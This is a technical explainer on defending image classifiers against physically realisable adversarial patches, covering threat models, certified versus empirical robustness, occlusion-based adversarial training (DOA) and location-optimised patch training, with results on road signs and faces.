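# Adversarial training against physically realisable patch attacks, and how it differs from certified defences

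## Patch attacks, threat models and two kinds of guarantee

An adversarial patch is a visible region of an image, often a printed sticker, whose pixels an attacker has chosen to make an image classifier give the wrong answer. The rest of the image is unchanged. An attacker can stick a patch on a road sign or lay it on a table, and needs no access to the computer that will process the photograph. Earlier work on adversarial examples mostly studied faint noise spread over every pixel of a digital image, which is hard to reproduce in print.

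*IPG* (2025), a paper on generating patches for training, sorts the defences into certified defences, methods that detect and remove the patch, and robust training. Adversarial training belongs to the last group. The developer makes patches against the current classifier, trains it on images that carry them, and then measures how often fresh attacks still succeed. With a certified defence, the developer proves for individual images that no patch of a stated size can make the answer wrong. Results for both are reported as a percentage of test images, but the certified percentage counts images with such a proof, while the percentage for adversarial training depends on which attacks were tried.

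### Classifiers, losses and gradients

An image classifier is a function from the pixel values of an image to a probability for each class on a fixed list. A colour image of 32×32 pixels has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The class with the highest probability is the prediction. A developer sets the function's many adjustable weights, θ, using a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that grows as the classifier does worse on image x with true label y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the true label. It is about 0.01 when that probability is 99% and about 4.6 when it is 1%. The gradient of the loss shows how the loss would change with a small change in each weight. Training repeatedly computes this gradient and moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

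A gradient-based attack runs the same computation with the weights fixed. The attacker works out how the loss changes with each pixel and moves the pixels uphill. The standard version is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used both to attack classifiers and to train them. One step of it is

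xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient, so every pixel value goes up or down by the same small amount α. The projection Π then moves any value that has left the allowed range back to its edge.

A run of PGD can get stuck on a minor peak of the loss, so attackers often restart it from new random points and keep the result that is worst for the classifier. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 points around each of several images and found that the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They took this as a sign that PGD is about as strong as any attack that relies on gradients alone. But they tested faint changes to the whole image. A patch attacker also has to choose where to put the patch, and the result does not automatically extend to that search.

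### The toaster sticker, the glasses and the stop sign

The best-known patch turns other objects into toasters. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, looked for a single sticker p that would make a classifier report a chosen class in any scene at all. They wrote the goal as

maximise over p: E[ log Pr(toaster | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

Here A pastes the patch into image x at location l after a transformation t, such as a rotation or a change of scale, and E is the average over random draws of x, l and t. The computer repeatedly draws an image, a location and a transformation, pastes in the patch, computes the gradient of the toaster probability with respect to the patch's pixels, and adjusts those pixels. Because the patch has to work on average over all these draws, it cannot depend on any one background.

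Brown and colleagues trained one patch against five classifiers at once, then printed it on an ordinary colour printer. VGG16, one of the five, labelled a photograph of a banana on a table as a banana with 97% confidence. With the patch beside the banana, it labelled the photograph as a toaster with 99% confidence. As a control, they pasted in a picture of a real toaster, which worked far less well at the same sizes. They suggest, but did not separately test, that a classifier trained to give one label per photograph has to learn which item is the most salient, and that the optimised patch is more salient than any real object. They advise keeping the patch within 20 degrees of upright. On a phone app they had not trained against, it had some effect only when it filled a good part of the frame.

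A year earlier, in 2016, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues had attacked face recognition in *Accessorize to a Crime*. They changed only the pixels on the front of a pair of eyeglass frames, about 6.5% of a 224×224 face image. They added terms to the loss that penalise abrupt colour changes and colours a printer cannot reproduce, printed the frames for about $0.22, and wore them. Three of the researchers tried to avoid being recognised as themselves and succeeded in at least 80% of the photographs, although one needed larger frames against one of the two networks. Impersonating a particular person was less reliable, with success rates from 16% to 100% depending on who was imitating whom.

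The third attack uses black and white stickers on a stop sign. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, shaped the stickers to look like graffiti and optimised them over photographs from many distances and angles. Their classifier labelled the sign Speed Limit 45 in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the frames they sampled from a car driving towards it. They had cropped each frame to the sign by hand. With a rougher random crop instead, the share of images labelled Speed Limit 45 fell to about 70%.

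Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, used the three attacks together to test a defence, and this report uses "physically realisable" in their sense. They simulated the stickers, frames and patches on digital images instead of printing them, and did not model changes in viewpoint or printing errors. A real attacker must also cope with glare, angles and bad ink, so Wu and colleagues treat accuracy under simulation as a lower bound on accuracy against the same attack done physically. That is reasonable as long as the simulated attack is well optimised and the real attacker uses the same kind of attack. *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (2022), a survey, also counts interference with the camera's imaging process as a physical attack, which pasting a rectangle into a picture does not simulate.

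The variety of physical attacks has since grown considerably. A table in Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025), *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, includes attacks using patches, stickers, clothing, projected light and acoustic signals, and many of these attacks target systems that locate people or vehicles in a scene. Defences have not caught up, and Liu and Xu (2025), in *From Vulnerability to Robustness*, still list physical-world resilience as an open challenge, along with adaptive attackers, who design their attacks around the defence they face.

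### The patched image and the min-max objective

One formula covers all of these attacks once they are digital:

x' = (1 − m) · x + m · d

The mask m is the same size as the image, with a 1 at each pixel the patch covers and a 0 everywhere else. The array d holds the patch's content. The multiplication is pixel by pixel, so x' equals d inside the patch and the original x outside it. For example, if a pixel has the value 0.30 and the attacker wants 0.95, setting m to 1 and d to 0.95 there gives 0 × 0.30 + 1 × 0.95 = 0.95. *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (Rao, Stutz and Schiele, 2020) and *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) both define a patch with this formula, though *CertMask* uses different letters. The first paper applies it to adversarial training and the second to a certified defence.

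The formula also shows how patches differ from the older setting of faint noise. There, an attacker may change every pixel by up to a small amount, such as 0.03, whereas a patch attacker may change only a few pixels, but to any value from 0 to 1. PGD needs little adjustment for this. Rao and colleagues multiply the signed gradient by m, so that only the patch's pixels change, and clip the result to between 0 and 1. An 8×8 colour patch gives the attacker 8 × 8 × 3 = 192 numbers to set.

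Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training objective. Mądry and colleagues stated the general form, with S as the set of changes that the attacker may make:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

For patches, the inner maximum runs over the allowed masks m and contents d, and the loss applies to the patched image:

min over θ of E[ max over m, d of L(θ, (1 − m) · x + m · d, y) ]

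In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the patch that most raises the loss on a given image, and in the outer problem, the developer looks for weights that keep the loss low even with that patch. If the developer could bring the inner maximum close to zero on an image, no allowed patch would work on it, and the objective would amount to a guarantee. But nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network in reasonable time, so developers train on the best patch that PGD finds. Wu and colleagues, for instance, use an adversarial rectangle. This training lowers the loss on patches the attack can find, but doesn't guarantee a low loss on those it misses. Some certified defences instead compute an upper bound on the same maximum, for example with interval arithmetic.

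### What the attacker may do

A robustness figure cannot be interpreted without a threat model, the stated limits on the attacker. Small differences in these limits can change the figure substantially.

Size comes first. Papers give it either as a side length or as a share of the pixels, and the arithmetic is simple.

| Patch | Image | Share of the pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 32×32 | 4 / 1,024 = 0.4% |
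| 5×5 | 32×32 | 25 / 1,024 = 2.4% |
| 8×8 | 32×32 | 64 / 1,024 = 6.25% |
| 32×32 | 224×224 | 1,024 / 50,176 = 2.0% |
| 50×50 | 224×224 | 2,500 / 50,176 = 5.0% |

Lyu and colleagues test patches covering 0.4% and 2.4% of 32×32 images and 1%, 2% and 3% of larger ones, and describe these as the common sizes. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) also gives 32 pixels, or 2%, as the usual choice for large images. Rao and colleagues trained and tested with 8×8 patches on 32×32 images. These patches have more than two and a half times the area of a 5×5 patch, which covers 2.4% of the image, so their accuracies are not directly comparable with certified accuracies at 2.4%.

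Whether the defender knows the patch size also matters. Lyu and colleagues assume the defender does, while *Concept-Based Masking* (2025) requires only that the patch be much smaller than the image. A proof needs some stated limit on size, since an unlimited patch could cover the whole image.

Most work assumes a square patch. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) point out in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* that the attacker can leave some pixels of the square unchanged, so a proof against all squares of a given size also covers every shape that fits inside one. It does not cover every shape of equal area. For example, a strip of 1×25 pixels has the same area as a 5×5 square but does not fit inside one. Eyeglass frames cover only 6.5% of a face image but stretch across most of the face, so a square big enough to contain them would cover far more of the image. Multiple patches raise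 the same difficulty, because two small stickers in opposite corners do not fit in one small square. According to *PatchDEMUX* (2025), a certified defence for images with several labels, the popular setting is a single patch.

An attacker may also be able to choose where the patch goes. A square of side k fits into an image of side n in (n − k + 1)² places, which is 784 for a 5×5 patch on a 32×32 image and 37,249 for a 32×32 patch on a 224×224 image. Chiang and colleagues distinguish a weak attacker, who can use only the corners, from a stronger one who can use any of these places. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025) pasted ready-made patches at every second pixel position across 50,000 photographs. Of the images that a standard network had classified correctly, 61% were still classified correctly with a 50×50 patch in a random place,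 but only 16% with the same patch in the worst place for each image. Testing a defence with randomly placed patches may therefore overstate its robustness several times over.

Whether the patch may cover the object is a separate decision, and researchers have made nearly opposite choices. Rao and colleagues keep the patch off the central 10×10 pixels, where they assume the essential features lie. A patch that hides the whole object might leave no right answer, and when they dropped the rule, they saw accuracy fall simply because of occlusion. Eykholt and colleagues require their stickers to lie on the sign, because a vandal can reach the sign but cannot control what is behind it. When Kimhi and colleagues used a segmentation model, which marks the pixels belonging to objects, to place the 50×50 patch over the object, the share of images still classified correctly dropped from 61% to 54%.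 Accuracy in a test that keeps the patch out of the middle of the image is therefore weak evidence of robustness to a sticker in the middle of a sign.

The attacker optimises an image-specific patch for a single image, while a universal patch, like the toaster sticker, has to work on many. Universal patches are closer to what someone could print and leave in the street, but they have to cover more of the image. Brown and colleagues contrast theirs with an earlier attack in which changing one pixel of a 32×32 image, 0.1% of it, was enough to cause an error on most images. A targeted attack, like the toaster sticker, tries to produce a chosen wrong label, while an untargeted attack tries to produce any wrong label.

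A cautious defender assumes an image-specific, untargeted attacker. Such an attacker could use any universal patch on every image, and a successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted one. A classifier that withstood every image-specific, untargeted patch would therefore withstand universal and targeted patches too, provided they stayed within the same limits on size and location. A cautious defender also assumes a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the model's weights. Eykholt and colleagues justify this assumption for cars by noting that an attacker could reconstruct a close approximation of the model from the vehicle's systems.

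### Certified, true and empirical accuracy

Once the threat model is fixed, every classifier has a true robust accuracy. Chiang and colleagues define it by the worst case, as the fraction of images that the classifier labels correctly under every allowed combination of patch contents and location.

A classifier's true robust accuracy is the share of images it classifies correctly whatever allowed patch an attacker applies. Nobody can compute it by trying every patch. With 256 levels per colour value, an 8×8 colour patch has 256¹⁹² possible contents, a number with 463 digits, at each of its 625 positions on a 32×32 image. Researchers can instead get an upper bound by attacking each image and measuring the share the classifier still gets right, which is called the empirical robust accuracy. They can also look for a certificate for each image, which is a proof that no allowed patch makes the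 defended classifier wrong on it. The share of images with a certificate is the certified accuracy, a lower bound on the true robust accuracy.

The order of the three figures follows from looking at one image at a time. If the image has a certificate, no allowed patch works on it, so it counts towards the true accuracy as well. And if no allowed patch works, then none of the patches that the tester tried can have worked, because those are some of the allowed ones, so the image also counts towards the empirical accuracy. Every certified image is therefore truly robust, and every truly robust image survives the test. Averaged over the test set,

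certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy

Clean accuracy, the share of images classified correctly with no attack, is at least as high as all three, because an attacker who may choose any content can also leave the pixels unchanged.

Ten imaginary test images show how the gaps arise. The last column holds what an all-knowing observer would see.

| Images | Correct without a patch | Attack succeeded | Certificate found | Truly robust |
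|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 5 and 6 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 7 | yes | no | no | no |
| 8 and 9 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 10 | no | not needed | no | no |

Clean accuracy is 90%, empirical robust accuracy 70%, true robust accuracy 60% and certified accuracy 40%. The developer sees every column except the last, and so knows only that true robust accuracy lies between 40% and 70%. Images 5, 6 and 7 have the same results in the columns the developer can see. With the classifier unchanged, a longer attack might find the patch that breaks image 7, lowering empirical robust accuracy to 60%, and a tighter proof method might certify image 5, raising certified accuracy to 50%.

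So certified accuracy may be low because the classifier is fragile or because the proof is crude, and a high empirical accuracy may reflect a weak attack rather than a robust classifier. Mistaking a weak attack for a robust classifier is the more dangerous error for anyone deploying a system. Chiang and colleagues re-attacked two published patch defences with attacks that took the defence into account, and most of the reported robustness disappeared.

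The ordering of certified and empirical accuracy holds only for the same classifier under the same threat model, so a certified accuracy of 50% against 5×5 patches is consistent with an empirical accuracy of 40% against 8×8 patches. The ordering also assumes certified recovery, which guarantees that the label stays correct. Certified detection guarantees only that a harmful patch raises an alert.

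### The datasets

Five collections of images supply nearly all the results.

- CIFAR-10: 32×32 colour images in 10 classes, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, of which Rao and colleagues attack the first 1,000.
- GTSRB, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark: 43 classes of road sign, in a 32×32 version with 1,273 test images in the work of Rao and colleagues.
- LISA: 47 kinds of US traffic sign, from which Wu and colleagues keep 16 and run the sticker attack on just 40 stop signs, so that a single sign is worth 2.5 percentage points.
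- VGGFace: 2.6 million photographs of 2,622 people, cut down by Wu and colleagues to ten people and 470 test images of 224×224 pixels.
- ImageNet: photographs in 1,000 classes, with 50,000 validation images that researchers usually resize to 224×224.

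## Training on rectangular occlusions

In 2019, the usual way to make a classifier robust was to train it against faint noise spread over the whole image. Wu and colleagues found that year that this training helps only a little against physical attacks such as stickers and eyeglass frames. They proposed training instead against an attacker who places one small rectangle in the image and fills it with whatever content does the most damage. They named the method Defense against Occlusion Attacks (DOA) and called it "the first effective generic defense" against physically realisable attacks.

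### Why training against faint noise did not help

Wu and colleagues tested what they considered the two most scalable and effective methods of the time. One was the PGD adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, including a curriculum version that strengthens the attack as training goes on. The other was randomised smoothing, in which the defender classifies many copies of the image, each with different random noise added, and returns the most common label. If one label wins by a wide enough margin, a theorem guarantees that no small enough change to the image would alter the answer.

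Neither curriculum adversarial training nor randomised smoothing defended well against these attacks. With stickers optimised for 1,000 iterations on the 40 stop signs, an undefended classifier read 25% of the signs correctly, compared with 42.5% for curriculum adversarial training and 62.5% for randomised smoothing. Both methods also did poorly against the eyeglass frames. Wu and colleagues describe their effectiveness as "very limited", which slightly understates the benefit of smoothing, although a car that misreads 37.5% of stop signs is still unsafe.

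Wu and colleagues tested whether classifiers trained against faint noise were vulnerable to physical attacks because the training had failed to make them robust even to noise, or because it had prepared them for the wrong attack. When they attacked the same classifiers with the noise used in training, the classifiers were much more robust to it than to the physical attacks. The problem was therefore the attack model, not adversarial training itself.

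A patch attack can change an image more than an attack that makes small changes to every pixel. Suppose that training allows each colour value to change by up to 8/255, or about 0.031. A 32×32 image has 3,072 values, so the largest total change, measured as a Euclidean distance, is 0.031 × √3,072 ≈ 1.7. A 7×7 patch covers only 147 values, but changing each by 0.5 gives a distance of 0.5 × √147 ≈ 6.1, and each change is about sixteen times the training limit.

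The guarantee from smoothing falls short in the same way. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label comes up with probability p, the guarantee covers changes up to a distance of σ · Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, this distance is 0.25 × 2.33 ≈ 0.58, about a tenth of the distance the patch can move the image. The 62.5% for smoothing is therefore an empirical accuracy, even though the method certifies predictions against small changes.

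### The rectangular occlusion attack

According to Wu and colleagues, physical attacks can all be carried out on the object itself, alter only a small part of it to avoid looking suspicious, and fool the classifier. A rectangle of fixed size that can go anywhere in the image and hold any content is a simple stand-in for all of them. It doesn't have to look like glasses or graffiti, because it is used to generate training examples.

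Finding the worst rectangle for a given image takes four steps:

1. Paste a plain grey rectangle into the image at one position and compute the loss.
2. Slide the rectangle across the image in steps of a few pixels and compute the loss at every stop.
3. Keep the position where the loss was highest.
4. Fix the rectangle there and run PGD on its pixels.

The search uses a grey rectangle because scoring it at each position takes only one pass through the network. Finding the truly worst position would require running PGD at every position and comparing the results. However, the worst position for a grey rectangle may not be the worst for an optimised one. A grey rectangle causes errors mainly by hiding parts of the image, so the search favours positions that cover features the classifier relies on. An optimised patch can also add misleading features, so it may work in a corner where a grey rectangle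 would have no effect. Rao and colleagues later optimised the patch's location along with its content.

Even with grey rectangles, the search is slow. A 7×7 rectangle fits into a 32×32 image in 26² = 676 places. Moving it two pixels at a time reduces this to 13² = 169, but the developer has to repeat the search every time a training image is used. A 100×50 rectangle fits into a 224×224 photograph of a face in 125 × 175 = 21,875 places.

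The faster variant uses the gradient to shortlist positions for the rectangle. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel of the unpatched image, squares these values and sums them inside each candidate rectangle. It then tries the grey rectangle only at the C positions with the highest sums, so C = 10 requires 10 trials instead of 169.

The overall time saved depends on the PGD steps that follow. Computing a gradient takes roughly as long as three forward passes, because it requires a forward pass and then a backward pass through the network. The table below uses 30 PGD steps as an example.

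| Cost per image, in forward passes | Exhaustive search | Gradient shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient for the shortlist | 0 | 3 |
| Trials with the grey rectangle | 169 | 10 |
| 30 PGD steps | 90 | 90 |
| Total | 259 | 103 |

The search needs 13 times less computation, but the whole attack needs only about 2.5 times less. Running PGD at all 169 positions would take 169 × 90 = 15,210 passes.

The shortlist is a cruder guide than the grey rectangle because a gradient describes the effect of very small changes, and a patch makes large ones. Squaring the gradients can also rank a region where a few pixels matter a great deal above one where many matter moderately. For example, a two-pixel region with gradients of 3 and 0 has a sum of squares of 9, so it ranks above one with gradients of 2 and 2, whose sum of squares is 8. But an attacker who moves every pixel by the same small amount gains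 in proportion to the sum of the gradients' absolute values, which is 3 for the first region and 4 for the second.

DOA is adversarial training with this attack. Wu and colleagues start from a classifier trained on clean images and fine-tune it on images containing the rectangles that the two-stage search finds.

### Results on stop signs and faces

The stop-sign test used the sticker attack of Eykholt and colleagues, again at 1,000 iterations.

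| Classifier | Stop signs read correctly under attack |
|---|---|
| Undefended | 25% |
| Curriculum adversarial training | 42.5% |
| Randomised smoothing | 62.5% |
| DOA, gradient shortlist | 84% |
| DOA, exhaustive search | 90.5% |

The stickers are several separate black and white bars, but the classifier had been trained on single rectangles with unrestricted colours. Its robustness therefore carried over to a shape and style absent from the training data. This result is also the best evidence for the mismatched-attack explanation, because DOA keeps adversarial training but changes the attack.

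On the full set of signs, without any stickers, DOA training lowered accuracy from the undefended classifier's 98.69% to 92.51% with exhaustive search and 95.82% with the shortlist. Exhaustive search gave more robustness but lost more clean accuracy, which makes sense if its rectangles more often hide the part of the sign that identifies it.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how common attacks are. Suppose that a share q of all signs carry adversarial stickers, and that the stop-sign figures hold for every kind of sign. The classifier trained with the shortlist then reads more signs correctly than the undefended one only if 59q is greater than 2.87(1 − q), which requires q to be above 4.6%. With exhaustive search the threshold is 8.6%. Hardly any road has that many altered signs, so DOA has to be justified by the harm that a deliberate attacker could do by choosing which sign to alter.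 For a stop sign, that harm may well be great enough to justify it.

For faces, Wu and colleagues trained with a rectangle of 100×50 pixels, about 10% of the image, and tested against the eyeglass frames of Sharif and colleagues. DOA did far better than the most robust versions of adversarial training and smoothing they had found. The shortlist again did slightly worse than exhaustive search. The shape of the rectangle mattered little as long as training used enough PGD steps, which is encouraging because a defender rarely knows what shape an attacker will choose.

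### How much the tests can support

The test used only 40 stop signs, so the estimates are imprecise. If we treat the signs as independent samples, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 78% to 96% for exhaustive search, 70% to 92% for the shortlist and 47% to 76% for smoothing. DOA clearly outperforms the undefended classifier, whose interval ends at about 40%. The gap between the two searches is fewer than three signs and could easily be chance. (Neither 84% nor 90.5% is a whole number of signs out of 40, so both are presumably averages over repeated runs.) All 40 images show stop signs, so the results don't measure how well DOA would work on an altered speed limit sign.

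The face test has more images (470) but only ten people. A classifier choosing among ten names can lose much of the information about a face and still pick the right one.

A more serious weakness is that the test attacks never searched for the positions where the DOA classifier was still weak. They optimised the colours against it, but the eyeglass frames sit where glasses sit and the stickers have a fixed layout. Kimhi and colleagues found, using ready-made patches, that position can matter enormously. In *Robustness Out of the Box*, Cosgrove, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020) studied attackers who optimise the location using only the model's outputs, and found that adversarial training was of limited use against them. Networks that represent an object as a collection of parts were much more robust on GTSRB and a dataset of everyday objects, without any adversarial training. The 90.5% is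 therefore best read as accuracy against stickers in the tested layout.

A larger retest on faces partly confirms the original result. In *FACESEC*, Tong, Chen and colleagues (2021), a group that included two of DOA's inventors, applied DOA to five face-recognition networks, each of which had to distinguish 100 people. They attacked one photograph per person for 200 iterations. Before DOA, the VGGFace network recognised 1% of people in adversarial glasses and 2% of people with stickers on their cheeks and forehead; afterwards, it recognised more than 70% in both cases. DOA therefore still helped with ten times as many people as in the original test, and it also helped against another kind of accessory.

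The robustness gained from DOA mostly didn't extend to face masks. Tong and colleagues simulated a cloth mask with a coarse grid of 16×8 colours, since fabric can't carry fine print. This leaves the attacker only 384 numbers to set, against 15,000 for a 100×50 rectangle. Even so, accuracy stayed below 30% on four of the five networks after DOA. On the fifth, FaceNet, accuracy against masks rose from 0% to 76%, but DOA worked considerably less well there against glasses and stickers. On their code page, Wu and colleagues offer DOA models for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 as baselines against "any patch attacks". Given the results with masks, a developer should not assume that robustness carries over from one accessory to another, or from one network to the next.

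The worst figures for DOA come from *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025), which proposes a camera that moves to get a better view and uses DOA as a baseline. The task was to decide whether two photographs show the same person, with a patch covering 8% of the image. Under the strongest attack tried, the DOA network withstood only 3.4% of attempts to impersonate someone and 4.5% of attempts to avoid recognition. I would not conclude much about DOA from these figures, because the attack used to train this version was weak. It took 10 PGD steps of 2/255 each, so no pixel value could change by more than 20/255, or 8% of the full range. A patch that started out grey would have ended up nearly grey, so the network would have trained on patches that were barely adversarial.

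DOA did better in the same study's test on rendered 3D objects. It withstood about 93% of the standard white-box attacks and 40% of the adaptive attacks, while the undefended network withstood none of the adaptive attacks. DOA is a retrained classifier with no extra component for an attacker to get around, so the drop from 93% to 40% suggests that the standard attacks were not strong.

### From simulated stickers to real ones

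Wu and colleagues tested only on digital images, arguing that attacks are harder to carry out in the real world than in simulation. *REAP* (Hingun, 2023) offers some support for this, using a benchmark of more than 14,000 traffic signs with patches adjusted for the angle and lighting of each photograph. Patches may be less of a threat under these conditions than earlier work suggested. But an attack's success rate in simpler simulations did not predict its success in the realistic ones, so the strongest attack in digital tests may not be the most dangerous on the road.

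A defence may also perform worse on photographs than in simulation. Zhao and Stamm (2021), in *Defenses Against Multi-Sticker Physical Domain Attacks on Classifiers*, bought six road signs, projected the computed sticker patterns onto them, applied matching black and white stickers, and photographed 90 combinations. An undefended classifier misclassified all 90. One existing defence, which smooths heavily textured regions, corrected none of these errors, and another corrected 22%. Their own method, when given the intended sticker locations, filled in those areas from the surrounding image and corrected 68%. They attributed most of the shortfall to slight misalignment between the digital plan and the actual stickers.

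They did not test DOA, which would avoid that problem because it never has to locate a sticker. Blur, glare or a curved surface could still reduce its accuracy if they make a real sticker look unlike anything in training. The 90 photographs are public, so this could be tested with little effort by running a DOA classifier on them.

DOA also only covers classifiers, whereas a car first needs an object detector to find the sign in the scene. *PBCAT* (Li, 2025) describes adversarial training of object detectors against physical attacks as little explored. Early attempts dealt only with patches, and *PBCAT* extends the training to a wider range of attacks, such as adversarial textures.

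DOA provides no certificate for any image, and Wu and colleagues asked whether robustness to physical attacks could be certified. Chiang and colleagues presented the first certified defence against patches at the same conference, ICLR 2020. For road signs, the certified figures are still modest. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, November 2026) certified 60.0% of 2,000 GTSRB images against any single square patch covering 2.4% of the image. Such a patch has half the area of a 7×7 rectangle on a 32×32 image, and the certificate does not cover several stickers spread across a sign.

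## Optimising where the training patch goes

DOA uses a plain grey rectangle to choose a training patch's position, then optimises the patch's colours. In 2020, Rao and colleagues instead moved the patch while optimising its colours. For comparison, they also trained classifiers on patches in fixed and random positions. Whether searching for a position was worth the extra computation differed between images of everyday objects and images of road signs.

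Position matters even for very small patches. Kimhi and colleagues shrank two of their ready-made patches to 10×10 pixels, or 0.2% of a photograph. When they put either patch in the worst place for each image, a standard network kept only about 30% of its correct answers.

### One iteration of the attack

The attack of Rao and colleagues is image-specific and untargeted. The patch starts with random colours in a random place, and each iteration has four steps:

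1. Paste the patch into the image and compute the loss. Suppose it is 1.20.
2. Take one PGD step on the patch's colours. If the step size is 0.05, a value of 0.97 that should go up is clipped to 1.
3. Shift the whole patch two pixels up, down, left and right in turn, and compute the loss in each place.
4. Move the patch to the place with the highest loss, as long as that loss is above 1.20. If the four losses are 1.15, 1.28, 1.10 and 1.35, the patch moves right.

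At the end, the attacker keeps the patch that gave the highest loss in any iteration.

Full location search tries all four directions in each iteration, which adds four forward passes to the one needed for the gradient. Random location search tries one random direction per iteration, which adds only one forward pass but often tests a direction that does not help. An attack of 25 iterations therefore takes 25 forward passes without any search, 50 with random search and 125 with full search.

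Both searches are rough heuristics. They compare the loss of 1.20, which was computed with the old colours, with the losses from trial moves that use the new colours, so the patch may move even if the new colours would have worked better in its original position. Checking this would take another forward pass. In the published pseudocode, the patch also stays in place if the best trial move would take it into the forbidden centre of the image, even when another move would have raised the loss.

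Moving the patch two pixels at a time also limits the search. Of the 625 possible positions for an 8×8 patch, 336 leave the centre uncovered, but a single run can reach at most 88 of these. The search can reach the others only by restarting from a different random position.

### Half clean images, and nothing in the middle

Rao and colleagues train on equal numbers of clean and patched images. Their objective adds the ordinary loss to the min-max objective for patches:

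min over θ of { E[ max over m, d of L(θ, (1 − m) · x + m · d, y) ] + E[ L(θ, x, y) ] }

In a batch of 100 images, 50 carry a patch made against the current weights and 50 are untouched. The untouched images are included to preserve accuracy on clean images. When the attack is faint noise rather than a patch, training on the same mixture gives better clean accuracy than training on attacked images alone, but worse than normal training.

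The inner maximum is taken only over masks that leave the central 10×10 pixels uncovered, so the search cannot raise the loss just by hiding the object.

Results on road signs give the rule some support. Saxena and colleagues covered part of each GTSRB sign with a blank 9×9 square. A normally trained network read about 97% of the signs correctly with the square at the border, but only 41% to 50% with it over the centre, because signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same once the digits are hidden. After training on masked signs, the network largely stopped failing when the centre was covered. The uncovered part of the sign evidently contains information that the normally trained network could not use, so the rule may exclude patches that a classifier could learn to withstand.

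### Results with 25 updates per patch

Rao and colleagues trained a small network, ResNet-20, from scratch for 200 epochs, using 8×8 patches and 25 iterations per patch. They chose 8×8 because the damage to an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier levels off at about that size.

The test attack was much stronger than the one used in training. It ran 30 restarts of 100 iterations and 3 restarts of 1,000 on each image, a total of 6,000 colour updates compared with 25 in training. An image counted as robust only if the classifier got it right in all 33 runs. The test images were 1,000 from CIFAR-10 and 1,273 from GTSRB.

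The table gives robust accuracy when the attacker uses full location search.

| Training patches | Forward passes per patch | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 1.2% |
| Random colours, random position | 0 | 0.1% | 20.1% |
| Optimised colours, fixed corner | 25 | 14.9% | 6.1% |
| Optimised colours, random position | 25 | 36.7% | 83.6% |
| Optimised colours, random search | 50 | 37.2% | 89.6% |
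| Optimised colours, full search | 125 | 54.9% | 89.4% |

The patches with random colours are a control for whether adversarial training works simply by getting the classifier used to missing pixels. If it did, they would work as well as optimised patches. On CIFAR-10 they were useless, and on GTSRB they gave less than a quarter of the robustness that optimised patches gave. A classifier trained on them learns to cope with missing information, but not with pixels chosen to look like evidence for another class.

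Searching for a patch position improved accuracy on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, full search added 18.2 points to the accuracy from random positions, while random search added 0.5 points, or five images. On GTSRB, random search added 6 points and full search did no better, with a difference between them of 0.2 points, or two or three signs.

A weaker test gives higher figures. With 3 restarts of 50 iterations, the full-search classifier scored 75.6% on CIFAR-10 instead of 54.9%.

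Rao and colleagues also tested a defence that filters the image instead of retraining on patches. It uses a sparse Fourier transform to rebuild the image from a limited number of wave patterns, to try to remove the patch. Under the same attack, the better of two versions kept 9.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 20.4% on GTSRB. The GTSRB result is about the same as that from training on randomly coloured patches.

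To find the remaining weak spots, they ran 1,000 short attacks and mapped where the patches ended up. Patches worked almost anywhere outside the centre against the undefended classifier and the one trained on random colours. After adversarial training, patches worked only in particular places. In the case they describe, none of the 1,000 attacks succeeded against the full-search classifier, but each had only 10 iterations, so a longer attack might still have succeeded.

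### Better colours or better positions

Full search uses four of every five forward passes to choose a position. A developer could use those passes to update the patch's colours instead. Rao and colleagues tested this by giving every training method 50 forward passes per patch, which allows 50 colour updates without a search, 25 with random search and 10 with full search.

The cost column below also includes the backward passes, on the earlier assumption that computing a gradient takes as long as three forward passes.

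| Training patches | Colour updates | Cost, in forward passes | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed corner | 50 | 150 | 23.1% | 8.4% |
| Random position | 50 | 150 | 64.3% | 80.0% |
| Random search | 25 | 100 | 37.2% | 89.6% |
| Full search | 10 | 70 | 43.5% | 76.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the best classifier in the study was trained without any location search. It reached 64.3% with 50 colour updates at random positions, compared with 54.9% for full search with 25 updates. Doubling the number of updates had raised accuracy by 27.6 points, a larger gain than full search gave. On GTSRB, accuracy with random positions fell from 83.6% to 80.0% with the extra updates, while random search reached 89.6%.

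The results with a patch in a fixed corner suggest why the datasets differ. On CIFAR-10, an optimised patch in that corner cut the undefended classifier's accuracy to 0.1%. If an optimised patch works nearly anywhere, the attacker gains little from moving it, and the training patches mainly need well-optimised colours. On GTSRB, the same attack left the undefended classifier with 87.5% accuracy, whereas patches in random places cut it to 4.6%. Most of the danger on road signs therefore comes from particular positions, and training has to include patches there.

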